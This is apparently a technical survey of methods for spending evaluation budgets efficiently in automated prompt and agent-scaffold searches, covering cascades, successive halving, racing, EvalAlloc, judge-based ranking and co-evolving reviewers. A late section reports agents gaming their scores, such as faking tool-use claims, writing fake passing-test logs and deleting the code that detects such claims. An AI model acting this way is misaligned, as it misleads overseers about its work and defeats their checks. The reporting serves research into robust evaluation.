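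How often a cascade loses the best variant depends on the first stage. Suppose 20 variants get 60 runs each, and the top quarter go on to a longer test. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 is on average about 9 points above the mean. If each variant runs on separate tasks, the best one still fails to reach the longer test about 28% of the time. This falls to about 11% if all the variants run on the same 60 tasks and any two get different results on 20% of them.

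### Rerunning the failures behind an edit

A first test can also use the tasks that prompted the edit. GEPA, the prompt optimiser that often returned its starting prompt at 250 calls, splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It runs the current prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks, and a model reads the logs, scores and error messages and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same batch and moves it to the full validation set only if it scores higher than the old one. A failed edit therefore uses a handful of runs instead of, say, 300.

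A batch of three randomly chosen tasks would be a poor filter. If a prompt and its parent get different results on 20% of tasks, a prompt that is really 5 points better has a 28% chance of beating its parent on the batch, while an equally good prompt has a 22% chance. GEPA's batch is more useful because it contains the failures that the edit was meant to fix. It mainly tests whether the edit worked on those failures, and the validation set then tests whether the edit helps on other tasks.

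That second check still takes many task runs. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's searches used between 1,839 and 7,051 task runs per benchmark. They needed only 79 to 737 runs on feedback tasks to reach their best prompts, and most of the runs were used for validation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using a smaller validation set, or varying which part of it each prompt is tested on.

GEPA also uses the validation results to choose which prompt to edit next. It finds the prompts that score best on at least one task, removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and draws from the rest. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen if it does unusually well on some tasks. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always edited the prompt with the highest average.

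Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* describes a similar filter for code as well as prompts. Imbue, a company that builds tools for coding agents, reruns only the failures the model saw when it wrote the edit. If the new variant doesn't improve on any of them, the search drops it. Imbue says this has frequently made searches more than ten times as efficient in time and cost, but gives no measurements.

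If testing uses nearly all the compute, a tenfold saving requires that fewer than one variant in ten go on to the full test. That is plausible late in a search, when most edits achieve nothing. Filtering out mediocre variants may also make a rare good one more likely to become a parent.

Both filters can reject an edit that helps with other tasks but not with those failures. They can also reject a real fix that works only half the time, since a single rerun may fail.

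### Successive halving and best-arm identification

A cascade has fixed thresholds, while other methods divide the remaining runs based on how the variants compare so far. Statisticians study this as a gambling problem in which a player has a fixed number of pulls to find the slot machine, or "arm", with the highest average payout. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) present TRIPLE, a framework that treats each prompt as an arm and each test question as a pull.

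The simplest method in TRIPLE is successive halving, which Shi and colleagues call sequential halving. It divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the lower-scoring half of the prompts after each one. With 30 prompts and 150 questions, there are five rounds of 30 questions:

| Round | Prompts left | Questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 or 8 |
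| 5 | 2 | 15 |

An equal split would give every prompt five questions. Halving uses fewer questions on weak prompts and gives the last two at least 15 each. But it drops half the prompts after a single question, and a prompt with 70% accuracy has a 30% chance of failing that question.

TRIPLE's second method, continuous rejection, can drop a prompt after any run, not just at the end of a round, once the prompt's score has fallen far enough behind.

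Shi and colleagues tested both methods with 30 prompts and 150 questions on 12 language tasks, leaving out tasks on which all the prompts did very well or very badly. The chosen prompts scored 12% to 16% higher, in relative terms, than those from an equal split. They also scored 3% to 7% higher than those from UCB, a standard method that tries to keep the total score high during testing while learning which option is best. A prompt search doesn't need high scores during the test, so it can use all its questions to find the best prompt.

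The advantage over an equal split shrank as the budget grew. Continuous rejection led by 9.7% with ten questions per prompt, but all the methods did about equally well with 30. Careful allocation therefore matters most when there are too few runs to test every variant properly, which is usual for agents with long tasks.

Two more methods in TRIPLE also use the text of the prompts. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar wording get similar lists. One method groups similar prompts and looks for the best group first. The other learns to predict scores from the numbers. Each result then helps estimate the scores of similar prompts, so a search can choose among 150 prompts with only 100 questions.

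In a complete prompt search, average accuracy over the 12 tasks was 59% with an equal split, 66% with continuous rejection and 72% with predicted scores. But these methods can drop a good prompt because its wording resembles that of bad ones. This would probably happen more often with scaffolds, where changing one line can break an agent.

Even with these methods, small differences take many runs to detect. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, extend the approach to cases where a prompt must also meet a second requirement, such as brevity. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the chance of missing the best acceptable prompt falls exponentially as the number of runs grows. The rate depends on the square of the smallest gap between the prompts, so halving the gap still quadruples the number of runs needed.

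### Racing

Racing drops a variant as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against it. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) uses racing in an evolutionary search for prompts. In its experiments, testing variants used 97% of the input tokens and writing them used 3%, a ratio of about 32 to 1. That is close to the ratio estimated from Fu and colleagues' scaffold search, between 30 and 50 to 1, although theirs compares money and this one compares tokens.

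CAPO divides its test questions into blocks. It runs all the current prompts on the first block and compares their scores with a paired t-test. If the population has room for ten prompts, CAPO drops a prompt once more than ten others are significantly better. It tests the remaining prompts on the next block, and continues until only ten are left or the blocks run out. CAPO also saves the results for each block, so it doesn't have to rerun a surviving parent on the same questions in the next generation.

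The test uses a loose threshold, with a 20% chance of a false difference in each comparison. A prompt is eliminated only if many others are better, which offsets the loose threshold because a single rival that scores well by chance can't eliminate a good prompt. A prompt that does badly on the first block but would do well on later ones can still be eliminated early.

Racing saved 44% of the test runs on average, but the final prompts were no better. With a budget of 5 million input tokens, CAPO scored 88.8% and 73.7% on two benchmarks with racing, and 89.2% and 75.0% without it. These differences are within the variation between searches. Searches with racing did find their first good prompts with far fewer tokens. Zehle and colleagues let the search use the saved runs for extra generations, which seem to have added little.

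### EvalAlloc: cheap scores to guide the search, more runs for the final choice

A search uses test results to choose which variants become parents and, at the end, which variant to return. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* that these two choices need different amounts of testing. Their method, EvalAlloc, replaces only the testing part of an existing search system.

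Each of their searches wrote about 80 scaffolds and had 300 tasks for testing them. EvalAlloc runs the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 tasks. It then looks for informative tasks, meaning those that some scaffolds solve and others fail. If p is the share of scaffolds that solve a task, then p(1 − p) is largest when half succeed. Because ten results give only a rough idea of p, EvalAlloc scores each task cautiously:

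I = 4 × (E[p(1 − p)] − 2 × SD[p(1 − p)]),

where E is the expected value given the results so far and SD its uncertainty, as a standard deviation. A task that five of the ten scaffolds solved gets a score of 0.73. A task that all ten solved gets −0.16.

The 54 tasks with the highest scores form a shared core. Every later scaffold runs on this core and on six more tasks, chosen for that scaffold from the most informative ones outside the core. Sixty runs instead of 300 bring the cost of guiding the search down to

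(10 × 300 + 70 × 60)/(80 × 300) = 30%

of the cost of testing everything.

The core tasks aren't typical, so a raw score on them isn't comparable with a score on all 300. EvalAlloc corrects for this with a response model, a statistical model that predicts whether a scaffold will solve a task. EvalAlloc estimates the tasks' characteristics from the first ten scaffolds and then keeps them fixed. For each new scaffold, it estimates only the scaffold's abilities from its 60 results, then predicts its results on the other 240 tasks. If a scaffold solves 30 of its 60 tasks and the model predicts it would solve 192 of the rest, its estimated score is 222/300, or 74%.

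When the search ends, EvalAlloc chooses the winner by successive halving. The first round uses 30 randomly chosen tasks and keeps 30 scaffolds. The next three rounds use 60, 120 and all 300 tasks, and keep 15, 8 and 1 scaffolds. In each round, EvalAlloc runs a scaffold only on the tasks it doesn't already have results for. The finalists all have real results on every task, so the last choice doesn't depend on predictions.

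Luo and colleagues tried this with two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks. Two test question answering from documents, one tests checking claims against several documents, and one tests instruction following. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran the tasks. The table shows average scores on new tasks and the share of all possible task runs each method used.

| Testing method | ShinkaEvolve score | Task runs used | AdaEvolve score | Task runs used |
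|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, return the last working scaffold | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| None during the search, successive halving at the end | 0.678 | 22.0% | 0.640 | 23.1% |
| A random half of the tasks | 0.691 | 42.4% | 0.689 | 49.3% |
| Cascade | 0.695 | 46.6% | 0.701 | 56.0% |
| All tasks | 0.697 | 84.4% | 0.709 | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 43.8% | 0.723 | 46.4% |

Full testing used only 84.4% of the possible runs with ShinkaEvolve because some scaffolds didn't work and the system didn't replace them. EvalAlloc therefore roughly halved the number of runs with both systems.

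EvalAlloc also had a higher average than full testing in all eight combinations of system and benchmark, but the evidence that it finds better scaffolds is weak. Each average comes from only three searches, and the spreads overlap. On the claim-checking benchmark with ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc averaged 0.728 (standard deviation 0.085) and full testing averaged 0.727 (standard deviation 0.018). The results do support the more modest conclusion that EvalAlloc did about as well as full testing with half the runs.

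The cascade in the table ran every scaffold on 60 tasks and only the promising ones on the other 240. If a quarter of the scaffolds had passed the first stage, it would have used 40% of the runs needed to test every scaffold on all 300 tasks. It used more, probably because a threshold based on earlier scaffolds becomes easier to beat as the search finds better ones.

### Why a rough score can be enough during the search

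Luo and colleagues reanalyzed 24 searches in which every scaffold had run on all 300 tasks. They hid most of the results, estimated the scores from what remained and checked how often the estimates ranked two scaffolds correctly. They looked only at pairs whose full scores differed by at most 3 points, where guessing would be right half the time.

| How each scaffold's 60 tasks were chosen | Close pairs in the right order |
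|---|---|
| Informative tasks, shared | 73% |
| Informative tasks, different for each scaffold | 67% |
| Random tasks, shared | 65% |
| Random tasks, different for each scaffold | 63% |

Testing variants on the same tasks helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out, as in any paired comparison, and informative tasks increase the benefit. Even the best method picks the worse variant in more than a quarter of close pairs. These mistakes do little harm to a search, because the two parents are similar and the system will choose again in the next generation.

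The scores have to be on the same scale. Raw scores on the shared tasks ranked the scaffolds about as well overall as the response model did. But the ten scaffolds with the highest raw scores were on average 1.0 points worse than the ten that really were best, compared with 0.4 points for the model's top ten. The raw scores mixed early scaffolds tested on all the tasks with later ones tested mainly on the informative tasks.

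A mistake in the final choice can't be corrected later. When Luo and colleagues skipped the final halving in the ShinkaEvolve searches and returned the scaffold with the best estimate, the average score fell by 1.7 points, and scores fell on all four benchmarks. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered the average by 2.9 points, and removing the response model lowered it by 1.2. Those two comparisons are noisier than the first because they required new searches, while the first used the same ones.

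The rows without testing during the search also show that choosing the final scaffold carefully can raise scores substantially. With ShinkaEvolve, successive halving among unguided scaffolds reached 0.678, closing most of the gap between 0.504 and EvalAlloc's 0.708. With AdaEvolve, it reached only 0.640, compared with EvalAlloc's 0.723, so guidance during the search mattered more.

### Where EvalAlloc saves less

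The saving in money can be smaller than the saving in runs. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens. Better scaffolds and informative tasks both tend to use more tokens per run, and EvalAlloc concentrates its runs on both. With AdaEvolve, it used 45% as many tokens as full testing, though one full-testing search that used unusually many tokens affected that average.

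EvalAlloc can also overlook some of the most valuable variants. If the first ten scaffolds all fail a task, that task gets a low score and will probably stay out of the core, so a later scaffold that solves it would get little or no credit. The random tasks in the final halving might reveal the improvement, but by then the search can no longer build on it. The same applies when a later scaffold fails tasks that the first ten all solved. This should matter more in long searches, where later scaffolds may be much better than the first ten.

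Shorter searches also leave less room to save runs. Testing ten variants fully is an eighth of the work in a search of 80 variants, but half the work in a search of 20, such as Fu and colleagues' search with o3-mini. In a search of 20, EvalAlloc would need 60% of the full number of runs before the final choice began.

EvalAlloc's reduced test uses 60 runs, slightly more than the 50 that most of the coding-agent searches use as their main test, so those searches already rely on scores from few runs. EvalAlloc's results suggest that they would gain more from choosing the tasks well and retesting the finalists than from cutting the test further.

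### Choosing tasks to suit the edit

EvalAlloc gives every scaffold nearly the same tasks, whatever the edit was meant to change. If an edit changes how an agent looks up the largest value in a database, tasks that never involve such a lookup only add noise. HarnessLens, a system introduced in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore chooses test tasks separately for each edit.

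HarnessLens starts by running the original agent twice on each of 30 tasks. Models sort the tasks by goal, read the logs and propose edits, each aimed at a particular behaviour. For each edit, the system picks at least five tasks, including some where the problem appeared, some related ones, and some that check whether the edit makes anything else worse. It runs the old and new versions on these tasks and has models compare the logs. If the intended behaviour improved and nothing else got worse, it runs both versions again on a second set of mostly new tasks.

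With five tasks and two attempts at each, the first edit takes 10 task runs in the first round and 20 in the second. The first round takes only 10 because the original agent's results already exist. The edit also takes 17 model sessions for writing, checking and comparing. HarnessLens counts each session or task run as one unit and stops at 200 units. After the 60 initial runs, the remaining units are enough for about two edits that reach the second round.

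The three rival systems had limits of 300 task runs (HarnessFix), 660 (Meta-Harness) and 4,800 (Self-Harness). The table compares HarnessLens with the original agents and with HarnessFix, the strongest rival, using average success rates on four benchmarks of customer service, banking, command-line and database tasks.

| Coding agent | Original | HarnessFix | HarnessLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 41.8% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
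| Codex | 40.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Pi | 45.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |

Xu and colleagues report these improvements over the original agents as relative gains of 7.6% to 13.6%, which correspond to absolute gains of 3.1 to 5.7 points. The test sets are also small. For OpenCode, the percentages imply about 13 more solved tasks out of roughly 240. HarnessLens never scored below the original agent, while Self-Harness and Meta-Harness scored below it in half of their tests.

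Choosing relevant tasks seems to matter, at least for OpenCode. When HarnessLens used fixed or random sets of ten tasks, it often found no edit it could accept, and the final scores on three benchmarks were the same as the original agent's. When it chose relevant tasks but judged edits only by their average scores, the agent improved on one of the three benchmarks.

HarnessLens needs an edit to have a visible effect on a recognisable behaviour. It can therefore reject an edit that makes many different tasks slightly more likely to succeed, because the improvement isn't clear in any one log. It also did little for the command-line tasks, which have few behaviours in common. Part of the saving comes from replacing task runs with models that read logs, so it depends on how well those models judge the logs.

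### How much shorter a generation becomes

In the earlier example with eight variants, 28 runs each and one machine, a generation lasted 38 hours. Saving 44% of the runs, as CAPO's racing did, would shorten it to about 21 hours. Halving the runs, as EvalAlloc did, would bring it to about 19. A tenfold saving like the one Imbue describes would cut it to a little over 4 hours, and testing would still account for almost 90% of that time.

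Even these estimates may be optimistic, because CAPO and EvalAlloc saved runs in searches with up to 300 test questions per variant. The example uses only 28, so it has fewer wasted runs to cut.

With many machines, testing in rounds can make a generation take longer. The example takes 14 minutes on 224 machines, but four rounds of successive halving would take at least 44 minutes, because each round needs the previous round's results before it can start. Successive halving would still reduce the bill.

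As the agent improves, the typical gain shrinks and takes more runs to detect, which also offsets the savings. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the runs only makes up for a 30% fall in the typical gain. A tenfold saving makes up for a fall of about two-thirds.

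## Replacing task runs with judgement or code inspection

Even a short test of an agent takes minutes or hours, while a language model can read the agent's code in seconds. If reading the code showed which edits help, a search could skip most of its task runs, and each generation would take little longer than writing the variants. SIFT, from Fu and colleagues, still uses test scores but combines them with a model's opinion of the code. ELITE, from Ren and colleagues, uses no task scores during the search.

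### SIFT: comparing agents in pairs

Once a new agent passes SIFT's initial check, a judge model reads the source files of that agent and one existing agent, and predicts which is more likely to perform well. SIFT doesn't give the judge the tasks or any results. It repeats the comparison with up to ten of the strongest existing agents, for a total of about $0.44.

SIFT turns these wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. Every agent i has a strength θ_i, and the probability that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

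P(i beats j) = θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j).

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore win three-quarters of its comparisons with an agent whose strength is 1. SIFT estimates the strengths that best explain all the comparisons so far. An agent with a few wins and no losses would otherwise get infinite strength, so SIFT also adds a small imaginary win for each agent in every pair.

The ranking affects which agent SIFT edits next. If r_b is an agent's rank with the judge, r_a its rank by test score (both counted from 0) and v the number of times it has already been a parent, its weight is

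w = e^(−(r_b + r_a))/(1 + v).

An agent that has not yet been used as a parent has a weight of 1 if it ranks first both with the judge and on test scores. If it ranks first with the judge but fourth on test scores, its weight is 0.05. The top agent's weight would also fall to 0.05 after it had been used as a parent 19 times.

While a new agent waits for its 50-task test, SIFT uses its parent's score. If the judge ranks the new agent highly, it can become a parent before its test finishes. The judge's ranking also helps decide which agents SIFT tests first.

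With o3-mini running the tasks, the best agent from a SIFT search of up to 30 steps solved 35.1% of the full Polyglot benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after writing 80 agents. Both searches began with an agent that solved 14.2%. A score on Polyglot's 225 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so SIFT's 4.4-point lead in one search could be luck. But Fu and colleagues repeated the SIFT search three times, and every result beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's, ranging from 32.0% to 35.6%.

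Much of this lead seems to come from the judge. Without it, SIFT reached 29.8%, and with the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge it reached 31.6%. The judge in the best search was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the one running the tasks, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's knowledge of programming. Parent selection mattered too. When Fu and colleagues removed the penalty for reusing a parent, the score fell to 30.1%. They ran only one search for each variation.

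### How well the judge ranks agents

Fu and colleagues checked the judge's ranking against measured success rates. For 50 agents from a Polyglot search, the rank correlation was 0.68, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge received only the sequence of changes instead of whole source files.

On TerminalBench, the correlation over 20 agents was 0.72 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.71 with the older GPT-5. The two judges differed more on the best agents. Among its own top five, GPT-5.4 put every pair in the right order, while GPT-5 got half right, no better than guessing.

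The earlier model of generation time gives a sense of what such a judge is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's ranking and true fitness, the expected change in one generation becomes

ΔF = iσρ − μ.

In the earlier example with eight variants, a correlation of 0.68 gives a gain of about 2.8 points. Comparing all 28 pairs at 15 seconds each takes 7 minutes, so one machine could finish the generation in 39 minutes. With 28 task runs per variant, the same machine would need 38 hours, and the gain would be 1.3 points.

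This estimate is probably too favourable. The measured correlations cover whole archives, which include weak agents that are easy to recognise. Eight edits of the same parent are more alike, and Fu and colleagues didn't measure how well the judge ranks such edits. In the example, the lineage gets worse if ρ falls below 0.28.

At the end of a search, SIFT returns the agent with the highest test score, but the judge's favourite can be the better choice. On TerminalBench, the top scorer solved 19 of the 50 search tasks and the judge's favourite solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The favourite averaged 36.7% and the top scorer 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%.

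The code helps explain the difference. The top scorer's main addition was a program that checks the agent's work, but a setting turned it off by default. The judge found this from the code alone, and also found that a new command-line tool started a fresh session for every command, although it was described as keeping one open. Neither fault was apparent from the variant's high score on 50 tasks.

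A similar test on 60 SWE-bench tasks gave weaker evidence. Over three repeats, the judge's top two agents averaged 51.4%, compared with 46.7% for the top two scorers from a search without a judge. Most of the gap comes from one agent in the second pair, which scored 51.7% during the search but 42.2% in the repeats.

### ELITE: merging seven edits into one

Each generation in ELITE starts with a model reading the current agent's code and a short history of earlier edits. The model then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at one weakness. Seven copies of the agent, all starting from the same parent, each carry out one proposal.

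A script then checks that each edited agent compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files. The parent agent reads a summary of every edit that passed, picks a few to read in full and looks for parts that work together. It leaves out parts that are redundant, incomplete, conflicting or too complicated, and writes the rest into a fresh copy of its own code.

A stricter script runs the merged agent through some simple exchanges to check that each tool call gets a reply, messages arrive in the right order and the agent eventually stops. If it passes, the merged agent becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the old parent stays.

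In one generation, two edits changed the tool that runs shell commands. The first reported whether a command had failed, but timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. The second returned all the lines but didn't report whether the command had failed. The merged tool returned all 100,000 lines and the failure code. A search that keeps only one child would have lost one of these improvements, at least for that generation.

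The table shows each system's average results over three searches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two tested systems used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
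| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro, a single score near 85% has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15/60) = 4.6 points.

ELITE trails the other two by 1.1 and 2.7 points, or about one and two tasks. These gaps are too small to show that testing produced better agents. ELITE's three searches scored consistently, at 85.0%, 85.0% and 86.7%, but all three were scored on the same 60 tasks, so performance on other tasks is still uncertain.

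The SWE-bench Pro scores also favour the tested systems, because these had repeatedly chosen agents by their results on those tasks. They gained over 26 points on Pro and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which is consistent with overfitting. But Pro may instead have had more room for improvement, since ELITE's gain was also much larger there.

ELITE's better transfer is promising but uncertain. On the 100 tasks from the other two benchmarks, it averaged 71.3%, compared with 63.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 65.0% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. If two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points for a single run of each. On that assumption, the 8.3-point lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 6.3-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is well short of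 it.

With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again scored lower than both tested systems on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%) but higher on the other tasks (59.0% against 52.0% and 56.0%). However, each tested system had only one search.

### Which parts of ELITE matter

Ren and colleagues also changed or removed parts of ELITE. The table gives the average across the three benchmarks. The starting agent averaged 62.7% on them.

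| Version | SWE-bench Pro | Average | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 76.1% | 3 |
| No validity checks | 59.4% | 52.0% | 3 |
| Best of seven children, chosen by testing | 91.7% | 74.6% | 1 |
| One of seven children, chosen by a model | 83.3% | 71.8% | 1 |
| One of seven children, chosen by SIFT-style comparisons | 85.0% | 67.7% | 1 |
| All seven ideas written as one edit | 78.3% | 72.1% | 1 |
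| One edit per generation | 81.7% | 69.9% | 1 |

Without the validity checks, the agents ended up worse than the starting agent. So ELITE still has to run its agents, but only in brief checks that involve no benchmark tasks. In the run that Ren and colleagues describe in detail, the final check rejected two of seven merged agents, one because its tool messages were out of order and one because it exceeded a call limit. ELITE keeps only one lineage and no archive, so accepting a broken agent would damage every later generation.

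Choosing the best child by testing gave the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, 91.7%. This version ran all seven children on the same 30 Pro tasks, which took 210 task runs per generation, or 2,100 over ten generations. It beat full ELITE by about four tasks on Pro, but its average over the three benchmarks was slightly lower than ELITE's. Neither difference is convincing because it comes from one search.

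Most of the other comparisons have the same problem. The low average for SIFT-style comparisons comes almost entirely from Polyglot, where the resulting agent scored 46.0%, 18 points below the starting agent. A search without task scores can therefore keep a variant that does badly on other work, but one search isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Why untested edits worked

ELITE made most of its progress in one step. In the detailed run, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven edits behind that update separately. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%.

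The seven edits averaged between 66% and 72%, well above their parent, even with the broken one included. So in the model of generation time, μ, the harm an average edit does, was negative. Picking an edit at random would have improved the agent on average, and with the broken one ruled out, almost any choice would have been good. Testing adds much less when most edits help by about the same amount.

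The starting agent had plenty of weaknesses for such edits to fix. It had to rewrite whole files, saw only the first 10,000 characters of any file it opened, and got no signal when a command failed without a message. A model that knows how programmers build coding agents can spot these weaknesses by reading the code. It probably learned much of that knowledge from public code and papers, whose authors had tested what works, so ELITE may depend on testing that other people did earlier.

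Progress was much slower once the agent was good. Four more accepted updates added only 5.0 points, or three tasks, and two of the run's accepted updates lowered the score. ELITE's checks could not have caught these declines, because the agents still ran correctly.

A second experiment suggests that ELITE can also improve a better starting agent. Ren and colleagues applied it to mini-swe-agent, an established public scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Over six accepted updates, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, a gain of seven tasks. It also solved four more of the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and three more of the 50 Polyglot tasks. The gain on Pro is about two standard errors if the starting and final agents get different results on 20% of tasks, and the researchers ran only one search.

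*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) provides further evidence that agents can improve without task scores. An agent edits itself after reading records of earlier self-edits, including the commands tried, the errors met and the changes made. If it had trouble reading a long record, for example, it might build a search tool that could also help with ordinary coding. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and share their records.

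With DeepSeek models, the search cost $4.03. Both final agents solved 86.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 81.7%, and their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 65.2% to 73.0% and 71.9%. The gains were less even with GPT-5.6 models. On Terminal-Bench, one agent rose from 43.8% to 55.1% and the other only to 44.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, one gained 2.5 points and the other none.

Yang and colleagues also compared SelfSearch with two searches that used test scores. SelfSearch did about as well for less money, but the other two searches tested each agent on only ten tasks. At an 80% success rate, a ten-task score has a standard error of about 13 points, so the scores gave little guidance. SelfSearch also began with a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting agent, which again left easy improvements to find.

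### When a variant games its score

Running more tasks reduces the noise in an average score, but rerunning a biased judge tends to produce the same mistake. Fu and colleagues noticed that their judge preferred cautious changes over new machinery, so it could miss an ambitious edit that works. The more variants a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the judge overrates.

A variant can also change the evidence that its score depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. Sakana AI describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing unit tests and later treated the log as proof that its code worked.

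Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this problem and wrote a scoring function to measure its progress. The software added markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model must have been imitating a tool's output, and the agent lost points.

One variant, node 114, removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The scoring function then had nothing to detect and gave the variant a perfect score, even though the false claims could continue. Another variant, node 96, reduced the problem somewhat without cheating and scored 1.67. A search that kept only the highest-scoring variant would have kept node 114. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the functions that checked them.

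Tests with real tasks have similar weaknesses. In Fu and colleagues' Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures occasionally proposed changing the evaluation software to give the agent more time or more retries. Fu and colleagues prevented such changes by restricting which files an edit could change, and ELITE's scripts impose a similar restriction. Such a restriction protects the scoring code, but it doesn't stop an edit from fooling a judge that reads only the agent's own files.

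Using scores and code inspection together makes cheating harder, because they tend to miss different things. The researchers read node 114's changes to discover what it had done, and SIFT's judge found a useless checking program in an agent with a high test score. Tests can also catch failures that inspection misses. ELITE's children looked reasonable enough to write and submit, yet one solved only 3.3% of the tasks, which even a short test would have revealed.

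### Evolving the evaluator too

If the judge stays fixed, a search has time to find variants that exploit its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge evolve too.

For coding, the system keeps a coding agent and a code reviewer in one codebase, and edits can improve either or both. It divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen version of the reviewer grades every patch, so all agents face the same standard. The system also tests newer reviewers during the epoch, using a fixed set of patches that people or tests have already accepted or rejected.

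At the end of the epoch, a newer reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on that fixed set, judged by a low-end estimate of its accuracy. The search then deletes the old reviewer's grades, because agents graded by different reviewers are hard to compare. The new reviewer regrades an old agent's work only when the search returns to that agent.

Noise also affects the choice of reviewer. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a new reviewer chosen for its higher measured accuracy can be worse than the old one by up to 2η. With estimates accurate to within 5 points, a replacement could lose up to 10 points. Testing reviewers takes less compute than testing agents, since a reviewer only reads a finished patch, but the set of labelled patches must still be large enough to keep η small.

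Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra as the model. The evolved coding agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a Huxley-Gödel search with a fixed evaluator. These percentages are consistent with a lead of two tasks out of 28 or four out of 56. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests, so the result supports adding a reviewer to those tests but doesn't show that a reviewer can replace them.

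Writing scientific papers is a purer case, because no automatic test can score a paper. Iacob and colleagues evolved AI writers and AI reviewers together, and checked the reviewers against real acceptance decisions on papers written by humans. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from one writer evolved this way and 21.8% from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. The two searches were about the same size. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without it the rates were 42.0% and 25.7%. No human reviewers read the papers, so the writers may only have become better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers.

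The reviewers had an exploitable bias towards AI-written papers. The one from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human papers. To correct this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine collects the AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and 32% of human papers. This removed most of the difference, but the reviewer became too strict with human papers, since half of those in the set had been good enough for acceptance. The method also rewards reviewers for rejecting every AI paper in the collection, including any that were good.

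The check on new reviewers works only where labelled examples exist, such as accepted patches, graded proofs or published decisions on papers. Without such examples, a search could still replace its evaluator, but it would have no way to measure whether the new one was more accurate or just easier to satisfy.

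## When writing good variants is the harder part

A search can only keep good variants that the proposer has already written. In the earlier model of one generation, perfectly accurate tests would raise the expected change to

ΔF = iσ − μ,

and further testing could not raise it any higher. With eight variants, a 5-point spread in true fitness and an average harm of 2 points per edit, that limit is 5.1 points, compared with 1.3 points from 28 runs per variant. Testing still has a lot to offer in that example. But if the spread were only 1.4 points, the limit would be zero, and faster tests would just show sooner that nothing had improved.

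### Problems with exact scores

Some searches have almost no testing problem. A search to improve a mathematical bound may need a list of numbers with a certain property, such as the centres and radii in the circle-packing problem that Xing and colleagues used. A short program can check the list exactly, so no candidate can score well by luck. Finding the numbers takes longer, and Gideoni and colleagues let each candidate program run for up to five minutes. Even so, ShinkaEvolve got through 500 to 800 programs per problem in about ten hours, or roughly one a minute.

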